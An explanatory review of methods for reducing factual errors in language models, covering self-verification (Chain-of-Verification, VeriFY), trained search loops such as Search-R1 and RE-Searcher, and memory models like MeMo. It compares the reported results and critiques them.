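For their longest task, Dhuliawala and colleagues had the model write short biographies. They scored these with FActScore, which breaks a text into separate facts and uses another model to check each one against retrieved passages. The score is the share of facts that are true. Multiplying the average number of facts by the average score gives a rough count of the right ones, and subtracting that from the average number of facts gives a rough count of the wrong ones.

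| Version | Facts | Score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise cuts the number of wrong facts from 7.3 to 3.5, while the number of right ones falls only from 9.3 to 8.8. The biographies therefore improve almost entirely because the model removes or replaces errors.

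The factored and factor+revise versions answer the questions the same way, so the difference between them comes from how the model uses the answers. Without the explicit comparison in factor+revise, the model leaves out more true facts and keeps more false ones. So a model can have good answers in its prompt and still revise badly. Similarly, in the Battleship game, better questions hardly helped until a program also chose the shots.

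The comparison itself can go wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a hypothetical draft that mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The model asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, answers "1836", and is supposed to detect an inconsistency. But both dates are right, because Texas was an independent republic in between, so a model that followed this example would flag a true statement. The verification question caused the error by asking about a different event from the one in the draft.

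Factor+revise scored 71.4%, against 61.6% for PerplexityAI, which searches for its facts. PerplexityAI still did better on very rare facts, where the smaller model probably had nothing to recall. PerplexityAI's biographies were also much longer, averaging 40.8 facts, about 25 of them right and 16 wrong. A reader who wants to learn as much as possible might prefer them to factor+revise's biographies, which had about 9 facts right and 3 or 4 wrong. Length alone doesn't explain the difference in scores, since cutting another model's biographies to ten sentences raised its score by only 1.4 points.

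### Tests on newer models

Llama 65B is an old model, and its drafts left plenty of room for improvement. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested Chain-of-Verification on several later models in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, using about 100 questions from each dataset. Chain-of-Verification raised average accuracy on HotpotQA from 80.8% to 83.0%, but simply telling the models to think step by step raised it to 83.3%. On common-sense questions, Chain-of-Verification lowered average accuracy from 80.0% to 78.5%.

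The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where accuracy doubled from 18.6% to 37.4%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If Tie and colleagues kept that format, the original score was below chance, which suggests that the original answers had a problem other than missing knowledge, perhaps in how the models presented them.

A more recent test was less encouraging. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The questions were about the molecular formulas of compounds, the energy involved in forming them from their elements, and the space groups of crystals, which describe their symmetry. The percentages are the share of definite answers that were wrong.

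| Type of fact | Without checking | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| Space group | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The method used four calls to the model per answer instead of one, and Polat and colleagues conclude that it made no real difference. When a program checked the formulas against chemical databases and gave the model the correct ones, the error rate fell to about 4%.

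The poor result probably has two causes. A request for one compound's formula is already narrow, so a verification question can't break it down much further. The model also seems to have lacked many of the facts, since its error rates for formulas ranged from zero on well-known compounds to 58% on the most recent group, which includes new drugs. These results don't contradict the earlier ones on lists and biographies, where the model could break a long answer into simpler questions about better-known people.

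#### Do models repeat their own mistakes?

The usual objection to self-checking is that a model will make the same mistake twice. According to *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. The results on the Wikidata lists fit this objection, because the model kept about as many wrong names as it would have if it always repeated its mistakes about birthplaces.

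But Polat and colleagues found that models seldom give the same formula for a rare compound when asked repeatedly. They sampled eight answers to each question and flagged an error when no answer appeared more than twice. For the rarer compounds, this caught 86% of the errors, and the most common answer made up only 21% of the samples on average. The models were making a new guess each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. A model could have detected this gap in its knowledge by comparing its answers.

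Noticing an error is not enough to fix it, however. Polat and colleagues give a formula that separates the two:

error rate after checking = e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb

Here e is the share of answers that are initially wrong, d is the chance that the check flags a wrong answer, and r is the chance that the model then corrects it. The second half covers harm to right answers, where f is the chance that the check flags one and b is the chance that the model then changes it to a wrong one.

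With the databases, e was 0.22, d was 0.82 and r was 0.97. If the checks spoiled almost no right answers, the formula gives an error rate of 4.5%, close to the actual rate. Now suppose that a model checks itself and catches nearly as many errors (d = 0.8), but can correct only a tenth of them because it lacks the facts (r = 0.1), and that it also flags 30% of its right answers and spoils a tenth of those. The error rate is then 0.22 × 0.92 + 0.78 × 0.03, or about 22.6%, slightly higher than the 22% without the check.

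Something similar happened with formation energies. Polat and colleagues added a check that flagged an answer when repeated samples disagreed, and told the model to try again. The share of errors flagged rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The check also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers, and overall only 46% of flagged answers were right after the second attempt.

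Even so, the right value was often among the samples. Choosing one of eight sampled answers lowered the error rate for formation energies to 21%, but for rare formulas, drawing more samples didn't help if none was correct. When a model lacks the fact, checking itself can at most give it a reason to abstain.

### Training a model to abstain when its answers conflict

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to do this with a method called VeriFY. The model learns from written examples of self-checking, which they call verification traces. A trace for the opening of the Forth Bridge might go as follows:

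1. The model gives its first answer, 1889.
2. A larger model writes a related question, such as "In what year did the Prince of Wales open the railway bridge over the Forth?"
3. The smaller model answers this without seeing its first answer, and says 1890.
4. With that question and answer in front of it, the smaller model answers the original question again, and says 1890.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and last answers agree. They don't, so the trace ends with an abstention.

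The trained model writes the whole sequence itself, including the verification question, but the user sees only the final answer or the abstention. Unlike Chain-of-Verification, VeriFY doesn't use the second answer to correct the first. In this example, the model abstains even though its second answer is right.

Altinisik and colleagues made the traces from 87,622 questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. They kept a trace only if the first answer was right and the judge found the two answers consistent, or if the first was wrong and the judge found them inconsistent. Without this filter, the model would have learned from some traces to repeat a wrong answer because it had given that answer twice.

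#### Why the false answers don't count

The traces contain some false answers. Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the text it is learning from. If a trace contains the false answer "1889", ordinary training makes the model more likely to write 1889, although the trace is meant to teach it to doubt that answer. To avoid this, VeriFY masks false answers, which means leaving them out of the loss. They stay in the text, so the model still learns what to write after a false answer.

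Altinisik and colleagues tried two kinds of masking. Minimal masking leaves only the false answers out of the loss, while span masking leaves out everything up to the last false answer. In the Forth Bridge example, the only false answer comes first, so both would leave out the same text. If the model had repeated 1889 in its last answer, span masking would also have left out the verification question.

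#### The F1 score

They measure the result with precision and recall, and combine the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In calculating recall, a question counts as missed if the untrained model got it right but the trained one declines to answer. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a model can't score well by refusing nearly everything. However, the measure treats a lucky guess by the untrained model as something it knew, so it penalises the trained model for declining to guess.

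The results below are for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on TriviaQA. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all questions. An abstention counts as needless if the untrained model got the question right.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Needless abstentions | Other abstentions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 77.0 | 22.0 | – | 0.9 | – |
| Training to abstain on past errors | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 86.4 |
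| Agreement between samples | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 90.4 |
| VeriFY without masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 90.6 |
| VeriFY with minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 91.1 |

With minimal masking, VeriFY cut wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7%, almost entirely by abstaining, while right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. The trained model declined some questions that the untrained model had answered correctly, and these made up 4.8% of all questions. Since right answers fell by only 2.7 points, at least 2.1% of all questions must have gone from wrong or unanswered to right. The method doesn't let a model look up facts it lacks when it answers, and these few corrections may come from chance or from the true answers in its training examples.

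Wrong answers were even rarer for this model without masking, at 6.6%, but it declined many more questions that it could have answered. Masking helped here by making the model less cautious, which isn't quite what one would expect if its main effect were to stop the model from learning falsehoods.

VeriFY's advantage over comparing several samples was also small for Gemma-2-9B. It was much larger for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 82.0 with VeriFY and 41.2 with sampling, because that model was poor at judging whether its samples agreed. On HotpotQA, which was not part of the training, VeriFY raised Gemma-2-9B's precision from 44% to 56%, so nearly half of the answers the model chose to give were still wrong. Sampling reached almost exactly the same precision.

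A model also has to be trained on its own mistakes. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on traces from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma abstained on only 1.5% of questions, and its precision was 79.9%, barely above the 77.8% without training. They suspect that different families of models represent uncertainty differently. A simpler possibility is that the two models lack different facts, so Qwen's errors are a poor guide to which questions Gemma should decline to answer.

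### Asking without a draft

Some methods have the model ask and answer questions before drafting an answer, as in Wu and colleagues' patent experiment. *SQuARE* (Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues, 2025) does this in a single prompt. The model usually writes three questions about the topic, answers them briefly, and then answers the original question. There is no draft to copy, but all the earlier questions and answers remain in the model's context.

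The researchers tested SQuARE on 200 questions from each of three datasets. They also gave the model five passages about each question, so the results don't show what it can do from memory. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on HotpotQA was 26.0% with the passages alone, 26.5% with step-by-step reasoning and 31.5% with SQuARE. For GPT-4o, the figures were 45.3%, 46.7% and 46.7%, so asking questions was no better than step-by-step reasoning. On TriviaQA, SQuARE beat step-by-step reasoning by one percentage point (only two questions) for Llama 3.2 3B and by four points for GPT-4o.

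Asking more questions didn't reliably help. With Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the number from three to ten raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 92.5% to 94.0%, left it at 33.5% on HotpotQA, and lowered it from 28.8% to 27.8% on ASQA.

The examples suggest that many of the questions didn't work as checks. To find the nationality of two anthropologists, the model wrote a question about the main areas of study of "Alfred Gell, a British social anthropologist". The question already stated his nationality, and the reply was about art and ritual. Writing such questions may still help by making the model repeat relevant parts of the passages, but it doesn't fill a knowledge gap.

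Another example, which Fleischer and colleagues put in the prompt for the model to imitate, concerns a band that supposedly topped the British charts with two singles. According to one of the replies, the second single reached number nine, but the final answer repeats that both topped the charts. The prompt therefore shows the model the same failure to notice a conflict that weakened the factored biographies.

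### Checks that change nothing

Many recent models are trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, and these reasoning models often recheck their own results without any special prompt. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to classify such steps in solutions to mathematics problems. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. Models also reflected most often on the easiest of the four problem sets, so the amount of checking was a poor indicator of how much a problem needed.

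A check that usually finds nothing can still be worth making. When Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck with an instruction to move on, three models' accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, and their solutions became 11% to 13% shorter. Whether the shorter solutions are worth the lost accuracy depends on how serious an error would be, as in the ask-or-answer rule.

Long and colleagues did better by interrupting selectively. They collected 10,000 earlier rechecks and recorded whether each one had corrected anything. When a model began a new recheck, a program found the 30 most similar cases and stopped the recheck if more than 80% of them had corrected nothing. Solutions were still 8% to 9% shorter on average. Accuracy rose by about half a point for two of the models and fell by 0.9 points for the third.

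These figures are for mathematics, where a model can often check a result another way, such as by multiplying to check a division. It has no second method for checking an isolated fact like a birthday, so rechecking facts from memory may correct even fewer errors. A similar record of past checks could show which kinds of factual question are worth asking again. The results in Chain-of-Verification suggest that these would include the birthplaces of people in a long list but not the formulas of new drugs.

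## Putting the questions to a search engine

When a model lacks knowledge, it needs an outside source, usually a search engine. In the simplest form of retrieval, the model writes no verification questions. A program searches once, using the user's question as typed, before the model answers.

A single search works when one page holds the whole answer, but it can fail when the necessary facts are on different pages. Suppose someone asks how many countries the basketball player Louis Dunbar's team has played in, a question adapted from an example in *STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters. A search for the original question will tend to return pages about Dunbar, but a page that gives the number of countries is probably about the team and may not mention him. The model needs the team's name before it can write the query that finds the number.

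*FutureMind* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single retrieval can do worse than no search. *RE-Searcher* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists results for Qwen2.5 7B that support this. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the multi-hop datasets, the model got 25.0% right from memory and 23.5% with a single retrieval. But on Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google, a single retrieval raised accuracy from 13.4% to 34.9%.

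### The search loop

The alternative is a loop in which the model decides what to search for next. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, set it out as an algorithm:

1. The model reasons about the question and whatever it has found so far.
2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers. A program watching for the closing marker stops the model and sends the query to the search engine.
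3. The program adds the passages to the text, between another pair of markers.
4. The model reads the passages and considers whether they help.
5. It either writes another query or gives its final answer, which ends the loop.

If the model does neither in step 5, the program adds a sentence telling it that its action was incorrect and it should rethink. The program also limits the number of rounds. The earlier reasoning, queries and passages stay in the input, so for the Dunbar question the model can search for the team he played for and then name the Globetrotters in its second query. Kang and Li's DeFT-RAG runs a similar loop using prompts.

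The order of the searches matters when a question sets several conditions. Yang and colleagues describe three strategies, and have a larger model recommend one to a smaller model. To find which Scottish railway bridge is over two kilometres long and opened in 1890, the model could list Scottish railway bridges, then narrow the list by length and date. It could instead start with length, the most selective condition, which leaves only the Forth and Tay bridges, and then check when each opened. Or it could search for each condition separately and keep whatever appears in every list.

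Searches miss things, and a bridge left out of one list can't be recovered later, so the three strategies can give different answers. If every search were complete, they would all give the same answer, and starting with length would only save effort. Yang and colleagues also found that the advice helps less when a plan is too complicated for the smaller model to follow. In the patent experiment, too, small models did best with questions from other small models.

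### Learning to search by trial and error

Small models are bad at following prompts that describe the loop. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 20.6% across seven question sets with Search-o1, a method that relies on prompting, compared with 18.1% with no search and 30.4% with a single retrieval.

Developers could train the model on examples of good searches, but writing enough of them is expensive. Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which needs only questions with known answers. The model attempts a question, a program gives the attempt a reward, and training makes the choices in high-reward attempts more likely. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises

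average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets its weight. The second term keeps the model from learning to produce strange text that happens to earn rewards.

Jin and colleagues tried two standard algorithms. One, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model tries the Dunbar question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average, and training makes everything the model wrote in it, including the queries, more likely. Each wrong attempt is 0.25 below average, so training makes what the model wrote in it less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, the question provides no training signal. The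 other algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction.

Under this reward, a model gets no credit for a good query if it then misreads the passage, and full credit for a useless query followed by a lucky guess. The method still works because, over many attempts, good queries lead to right answers more often. But "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a false answer, so the training encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe. The formula also has no penalty for searching, so the model has no reason to avoid needless searches.

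#### Why retrieved text doesn't count

The model writes only part of each attempt, since the passages come from the search engine. Suppose an attempt contains 200 tokens from the model and 1,800 from retrieved pages. If training applied to all of them, nine tenths of it would concern text that the model didn't choose and will never have to write. Jin and colleagues therefore leave retrieved text out of the loss:

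loss = Σ Iₜ × (loss on token t) / Σ Iₜ

Here Iₜ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from the search engine. The retrieved text remains in the input, so the model still learns what to write after reading it. Jin and colleagues report that this masking makes training more stable. VeriFY masks false answers in the same way.

*SSRL* (2025) describes a variation in which the model writes the "retrieved" passages itself, from memory. Masking these passages still improved results, so the benefit of masking can't come only from keeping outside text out of training. Masking may also help because, without it, training would reinforce every statement in a self-written passage when the final answer was right, including false statements.

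#### What the training adds

The table shows average accuracy over seven question sets for two sizes of Qwen2.5, from the results that Fu and colleagues list. Where a method has two versions, the table gives the better result.

| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9% | 27.6% |
| Prompted search (Search-o1) | 25.5% | 20.6% |
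| Single retrieval | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 32.5% | 43.1% |
| RE-Searcher | 40.5% | 44.9% |

Jin and colleagues report relative gains over retrieval without such training of 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model. These correspond to 12.7 and 5.5 percentage points over a single retrieval. The 7B model's accuracy was more than double its accuracy with prompted search.

Some of the improvement does not come from searching. Training the 7B model on the same questions without a search engine raised its accuracy from 18.1% to 27.6%, probably in part because it learned to give short answers in the expected form. Exact-match scores depend heavily on the form of the answer. The 3B model scored 13.4% when it answered directly but only 1.5% when it reasoned step by step, and it is unlikely that reasoning removed nearly all its knowledge. It is fairer to compare the 7B models trained with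 and without a search engine, which differ by 15.5 points.

As expected, the loop helps most on questions that require several facts. With the 7B model, Search-R1 beats a single retrieval by an average of 16 points on the four multi-hop sets and 8 points on the three sets of mostly single-fact questions. Even so, it answers only 19.6% of questions correctly on MuSiQue, a set filtered to remove questions that a model could answer by taking shortcuts.

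### Stating a goal and checking it

Search-R1's prompt tells the model to reason after every search, but nothing makes it decide whether the search succeeded. Fu and colleagues show why that might matter by running search agents twice on the same questions. Qwen2.5 models answered about as many questions correctly in only one run as in both, and sometimes more. GPT-4o was much more consistent.

Part of the instability comes from the search engine. Fu and colleagues replaced single words in queries with synonyms, or added or deleted a keyword. The search engine often returned quite different passages, with a similarity below 0.6 on a scale where identical results score 1. A model that happens to choose the worse wording may then use its remaining searches to follow up irrelevant pages.

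RE-Searcher makes the model write a goal beside each query. For the second Dunbar query, the goal might be "the number of countries in which the Globetrotters have played". After reading the passages, the model must write "true" if they meet the goal and "false" if they don't. If it writes "false", it rewords the query and tries again, with up to five searches in all.

Fu and colleagues first trained the model on about 1,000 example searches by GPT-4o to teach it the format, then trained it with GRPO. The reward depends mainly on the final answer, with a small adjustment for format and a bonus, weighted at 0.1, for correct true-or-false verdicts. GPT-4o mini grades these verdicts. It is given only the goal, the passages and the verdict, so it can check whether the passages contain an answer but can't independently check whether that answer is true.

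RE-Searcher beat Search-R1 by 8 points with the 3B model and by 1.8 with the 7B model. The larger model's gains came on multi-hop questions, such as those in 2WikiMultiHopQA (47.3% against 38.2%), while it did slightly worse than Search-R1 on Natural Questions (45.3% against 48.0%). This pattern is plausible because a model following a chain of questions has more chances to lose track of what it is looking for.

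RE-Searcher's 3B result is less clearly due to goals and verdicts. Thakur and colleagues showed a 3B Qwen2.5 model 4,000 example searches by GPT-5.4 before retraining Search-R1 on it. The retrained system averaged 40.5% on the same seven sets, matching RE-Searcher's score without any stated goals. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the example searches could account for most of the improvement.

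### Imitating a larger model's searches

A small model can learn a good deal about the loop from examples alone. In *The Fellowship of the Query*, Al-Maamari, Zerhoudi and colleagues (2026) had an 80-billion-parameter model attempt 5,000 questions. At each step, the model chose one of seven actions: break up the question, search, reword a query, extract a fact, combine facts, verify progress or finish. The researchers discarded some runs, mostly because the answer was wrong, and used the remaining 1,490 to train small models to predict the next action.

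Granite 4.1 3B matched the larger model's choice 44% of the time before training and 76% after. A simple program that looked only at which words appeared in the input matched it 71% of the time, which suggests that much of the skill is knowing what usually comes next. The larger model chose to verify its progress only about 1% of the time, so its runs contained few examples of checking for a small model to learn from.

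Al-Maamari and colleagues then separated choosing actions from writing the final answer. The table shows the results when the trained model took over one or both jobs on 149 new questions. The last column is the share of runs in which at least one recorded fact matched the retrieved text.

| Chooses the actions | Writes the answer | Exactly right | Recorded a matching fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 75.3% | 1.2% |
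| Trained | Untrained | 76.6% | 61.6% |
| Untrained | Trained | 76.9% | 1.3% |
| Trained | Trained | 79.5% | 63.9% |

Training the model that chose the actions greatly changed its note-taking but barely affected the answers. The gain from 75.3% to 79.5% could be due to chance, although a looser measure based on overlapping words showed a small improvement. Better searching could make little difference on this test, because each question came with its own collection of 5 to 20 documents and the model that wrote the answer could read the retrieved passages even without notes. The test also included only questions that the larger model had solved.

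The training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 65.5% to 55.2%. Developers can avoid this drop by turning on the added parameters only when the model is searching.

### When the user changes the question midway

A long search gives the user time to interrupt. Suppose someone asks which team Louis Dunbar played for and then, while the model is still working, asks how many countries that team has played in. Thakur and colleagues found that a model trained the way Search-R1 was may successfully look up the number of countries and still answer the earlier question, replying "the Harlem Globetrotters". They call this answer-target anchoring.

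One remedy is to interrupt the model with new requests during training. A program adds them at varying points in the search, deletes any answer the model has already given to an earlier request, and rewards only the answer to the last request. The passages found so far stay in the input because the model still needs facts from them, such as that the team is the Globetrotters.

To test this, Thakur and colleagues split multi-hop questions into a series of requests. Accuracy rose from 11.1% with Search-R1 to 31.3% with their method for Qwen2.5 3B, and from 36.6% to 44.6% for Qwen3 4B. On questions without interruptions, accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Training on similar simulated interruptions gave their models an advantage, but Thakur and colleagues also report improvements on natural conversations.

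They also tried rewarding the model for changing the subject of its reasoning after an interruption:

extra reward = tanh(λ × average of [sim(h, new) − sim(h, old)])

Here h is a piece of reasoning, sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and "new" and "old" are the user's requests with and without the latest one. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and λ controls how sharply it responds. If a piece of reasoning has a similarity of 0.8 to the new requests and 0.6 to the old ones, it contributes 0.2. This raised the 3B model's accuracy from 31.3% to 39.6%, but raised the 4B model's only from 44.6% to 45.1%.

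### Checking a draft by search

A model can also write a draft first and then look up the claims in it. The draft gives the model specific claims to search for, but a query that repeats a false claim may return pages that seem to support it. If a draft wrongly says that the Forth Bridge opened in 1889, a search for "Forth Bridge 1889" will return pages about the end of construction that December, whereas a search for "Forth Bridge opening date" doesn't assume a year. The same problem arises when a model asks itself yes/no questions about its draft.

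*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which Ashly Joseph first published at an engineering conference in August 2025, combines retrieval with Chain-of-Verification. The method, CoVe-RAG+, is intended for tasks such as checking whether a design complies with a technical standard:

1. The system classifies the request and retrieves standards, reports and design data, giving priority to recent and authoritative documents.
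2. The model writes a draft based on them.
3. It writes a question about each claim in the draft, answers it from the same documents, and gives the answer a confidence score.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the system retrieves more documents and the model answers again.
5. The model writes a final answer from the verified claims and flags any that it could not verify.

The third step fails to catch errors that come from outdated documents. The model will consult the same document again and confirm the error, quite possibly with high confidence, and nothing then prompts the system to search further.

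Joseph reports a FActScore of 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification alone, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the two combined. The abstract gives the improvement over both alternatives as 28%, which is correct for Chain-of-Verification, but the gain over retrieval alone is 17%.

A much more serious problem is that these figures match, to the decimal place, the three scores that Dhuliawala and colleagues reported in 2023 for the draft, joint and factor+revise versions of Llama 65B's biographies. Those biographies had nothing to do with engineering, and none of the three versions used retrieval. Three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and Joseph does not explain them. Joseph also names a 65-billion-parameter Llama 2, a size Meta never released. The scores should not count as evidence for the method.

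Joseph also had five engineers rate a sample of 100 answers. For factual accuracy, they gave Chain-of-Verification 4.6 out of 5 with retrieval and 3.8 without it. They didn't rate retrieval alone, so their scores can't show whether checking the draft improves on it.

Polat and colleagues checked molecular formulas against chemical databases and removed most of the errors, which is better evidence that looking up a draft's claims works. But a database of compounds is an unusually favourable source, because a program can look up a compound by name and compare the formulas directly. Few questions about bridges or basketball teams have a comparable source.

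### How much search reduces errors

To compare results from different studies, it helps to calculate what share of the errors search removes:

share removed = (e₀ − e₁) / e₀

Here e₀ is the error rate without search and e₁ is the error rate with it. The table applies this formula to tests that compare the same models with and without an outside source. For Wu, Lee and colleagues' descriptions, the error is how far the score falls short of perfect. In Xie and colleagues' test, declining to answer an answerable question counts as an error.

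| Test | Source | Without | With | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formulas, four models, checked in databases | Polat and colleagues | 21.7% | about 4% | about 80% |
| Descriptions by GPT-OSS-120B | Wu, Lee and colleagues | 39% | 24% | 38% |
| Answerable questions, nine models | Xie and colleagues | 44.5% | 31.2% | 30% |
| Seven question sets, Qwen2.5 7B, trained without or with search | Fu and colleagues | 72.4% | 56.9% | 21% |
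| Descriptions by GPT-5.5 | Wu, Lee and colleagues | 15% | 14% | 7% |

The effect of search depends on how much the model already knows and how good the source is. GPT-5.5 gained little partly because it could already describe most of the items well, but it might gain far more on questions about last week's news. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or a later model, so the effect on everyday questions is uncertain for the strongest current systems, though the GPT-5.5 result suggests it may be small.

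Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, cut factual error rates from 53.6% to 16.7%. This drop should not be credited to search. Blake says only that the figures come from OpenAI's own benchmarks at low reasoning effort, and does not mention search in connection with them. The two percentages most likely belong to two different models, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents the model as a step up from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra.

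The figures may not describe ordinary use either. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, mentions an internal OpenAI test of prompts designed to trick models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists, under hallucinations, a test on cases that users had flagged. If the 16.7% comes from either test, Blake is wrong to call it a floor for the error rate in real deployments, because both use harder cases than the average request. Flagged cases would also tend to exaggerate progress, because if users flagged them when an older model got them wrong, that model is bound to do badly on them.

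Blake also cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, in which web retrieval and extended reasoning together reduced hallucination rates to 8.6%. Without the rate for extended reasoning alone, it is unclear how much retrieval contributed.

### The errors that remain

Errors that survive a search have four main causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Even when the fact is available, the model may write a query that returns pages about something else, as when Self-Ask skipped the name of the whiskey maker and arrived at Bardstown. Rewording the query can fix this if the model notices the mistake, and Fu and colleagues' experiment with single words suggests a small change is often enough. The model is less likely to notice if the wrong pages contain an answer of the right kind, such as the opening date of the Forth Road Bridge.

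The search may find nothing useful because no page has the fact. The model can't distinguish this from a bad query by looking at one set of results, since both produce irrelevant passages. Trying several wordings is a reasonable way to test whether the query is at fault. If they all fail, the model should ask a person who might know, or abstain.

The page may be unreliable or out of date. RE-Searcher's verdicts do little to catch these errors, because a page that gives the wrong year for a bridge still meets the goal of finding the year. Comparing independent pages can help. Preferring recent and authoritative documents, as CoVe-RAG+ does, can also help, although a recent page can copy an old mistake.

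Finally, the model may misread a good passage. It might take 1889 from a sentence that gives the dates of both the end of construction and the opening, or give the answer to an earlier question, as in Thakur and colleagues' experiments. It may also answer from memory even when the passage contradicts that memory. More searching won't fix these errors, because the right fact is already in the input.

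Nobody seems to have reliably measured how common each cause is. Joseph attributes 12% of CoVe-RAG+'s errors to ambiguous requests, 8% to outdated standards and 6% to misread design data. That leaves about three quarters of the errors unexplained, and the doubts about the study's other figures apply to these too.

A simple calculation at least shows how the causes combine. Let q be the chance that the search finds a relevant page, s the chance that the page is right, and r the chance that the model reads it correctly. If these are independent, the model gets the fact with probability

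q × s × r

With invented values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, the chance of success is 81% for one fact and 66% for a question that needs two. If the model notices every failed search and tries one new wording, which also has a 0.90 chance of working, q rises to 0.99 and the chances of success rise to 89% and 80%. Further rewording can't raise the chance of getting one fact above 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. A model that searches again only when it finds nothing won't catch the remaining errors, because they come from searches that appeared to succeed.

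## Putting the questions to another model or a human expert

Another model or a person can answer a question directly, whereas a search engine returns passages in which the model still has to find the answer. A person may also know things that nobody has written down. However, neither a model nor a person usually supplies a page to check the answer against.

### A second model that has studied the documents

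In MeMo, a system from May 2026, an executive model asks the questions and a smaller memory model answers them (Quek, Lee and colleagues, *MEMO*, 2026). The two exchange only text, so the executive model can be any commercial model. The memory model has learned one collection of documents and answers without looking at them.

To prepare the memory model, a third model first turns the documents into questions and answers:

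1. It reads each document in pieces and writes questions about what the text states and what follows from it.
2. It combines related facts into questions that need several of them.
3. It rewrites questions that make no sense alone, such as "What did they propose?", and discards those it can't repair.
4. It writes questions that describe a person or thing and ask for the name.
5. It writes questions that connect facts from different documents.

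The memory model then learns to produce the answers from the questions alone. The fourth step exists because models often recall a fact in only one direction, as with Oasis and the Boardwalk. Hard questions tend to describe things without naming them, so the memory model must be trained to recall a name from a description.

Suppose a user asks who designed the Scottish railway bridge that is over two kilometres long and opened in 1890. The executive model works in three stages:

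- It splits the question into small ones about a single clue each, such as which Scottish railway bridges are over two kilometres long. The memory model answers each one separately, without seeing the others.
- If the replies suggest several candidates, here the Forth and Tay bridges, the executive model asks follow-up questions until one remains. The Tay Bridge opened in 1887, which leaves the Forth Bridge.
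- It asks for whatever else it needs about the Forth Bridge, in this case the designers, and writes the answer (John Fowler and Benjamin Baker).

Each stage has a limit on the number of exchanges. If no candidate emerges, the executive model answers from the first replies.

The table compares MeMo, run with a 14-billion-parameter memory model, to HippoRAG2, the strongest retrieval method in most of the tests. It also shows results for an ideal search that supplies exactly the relevant documents. BrowseComp-Plus has research questions that require several documents, and NarrativeQA has questions about books and film scripts.

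| Executive model | Source of facts | BrowseComp-Plus | NarrativeQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | HippoRAG2 | 56.1% | 21.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MeMo | 54.2% | 26.9% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ideal search | 79.7% | 51.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HippoRAG2 | 66.3% | 23.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MeMo | 66.7% | 53.6% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ideal search | 88.3% | 60.4% | 73.0% |

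MeMo's only large advantage is on NarrativeQA with Gemini, where it beats the best retrieval method by 27 points. Qwen got only half as many answers right as Gemini when it questioned the same memory model. But Gemini beats Qwen by only 9 points when both read the relevant documents themselves, so much of the difference probably comes from Gemini asking better questions or using the replies better.

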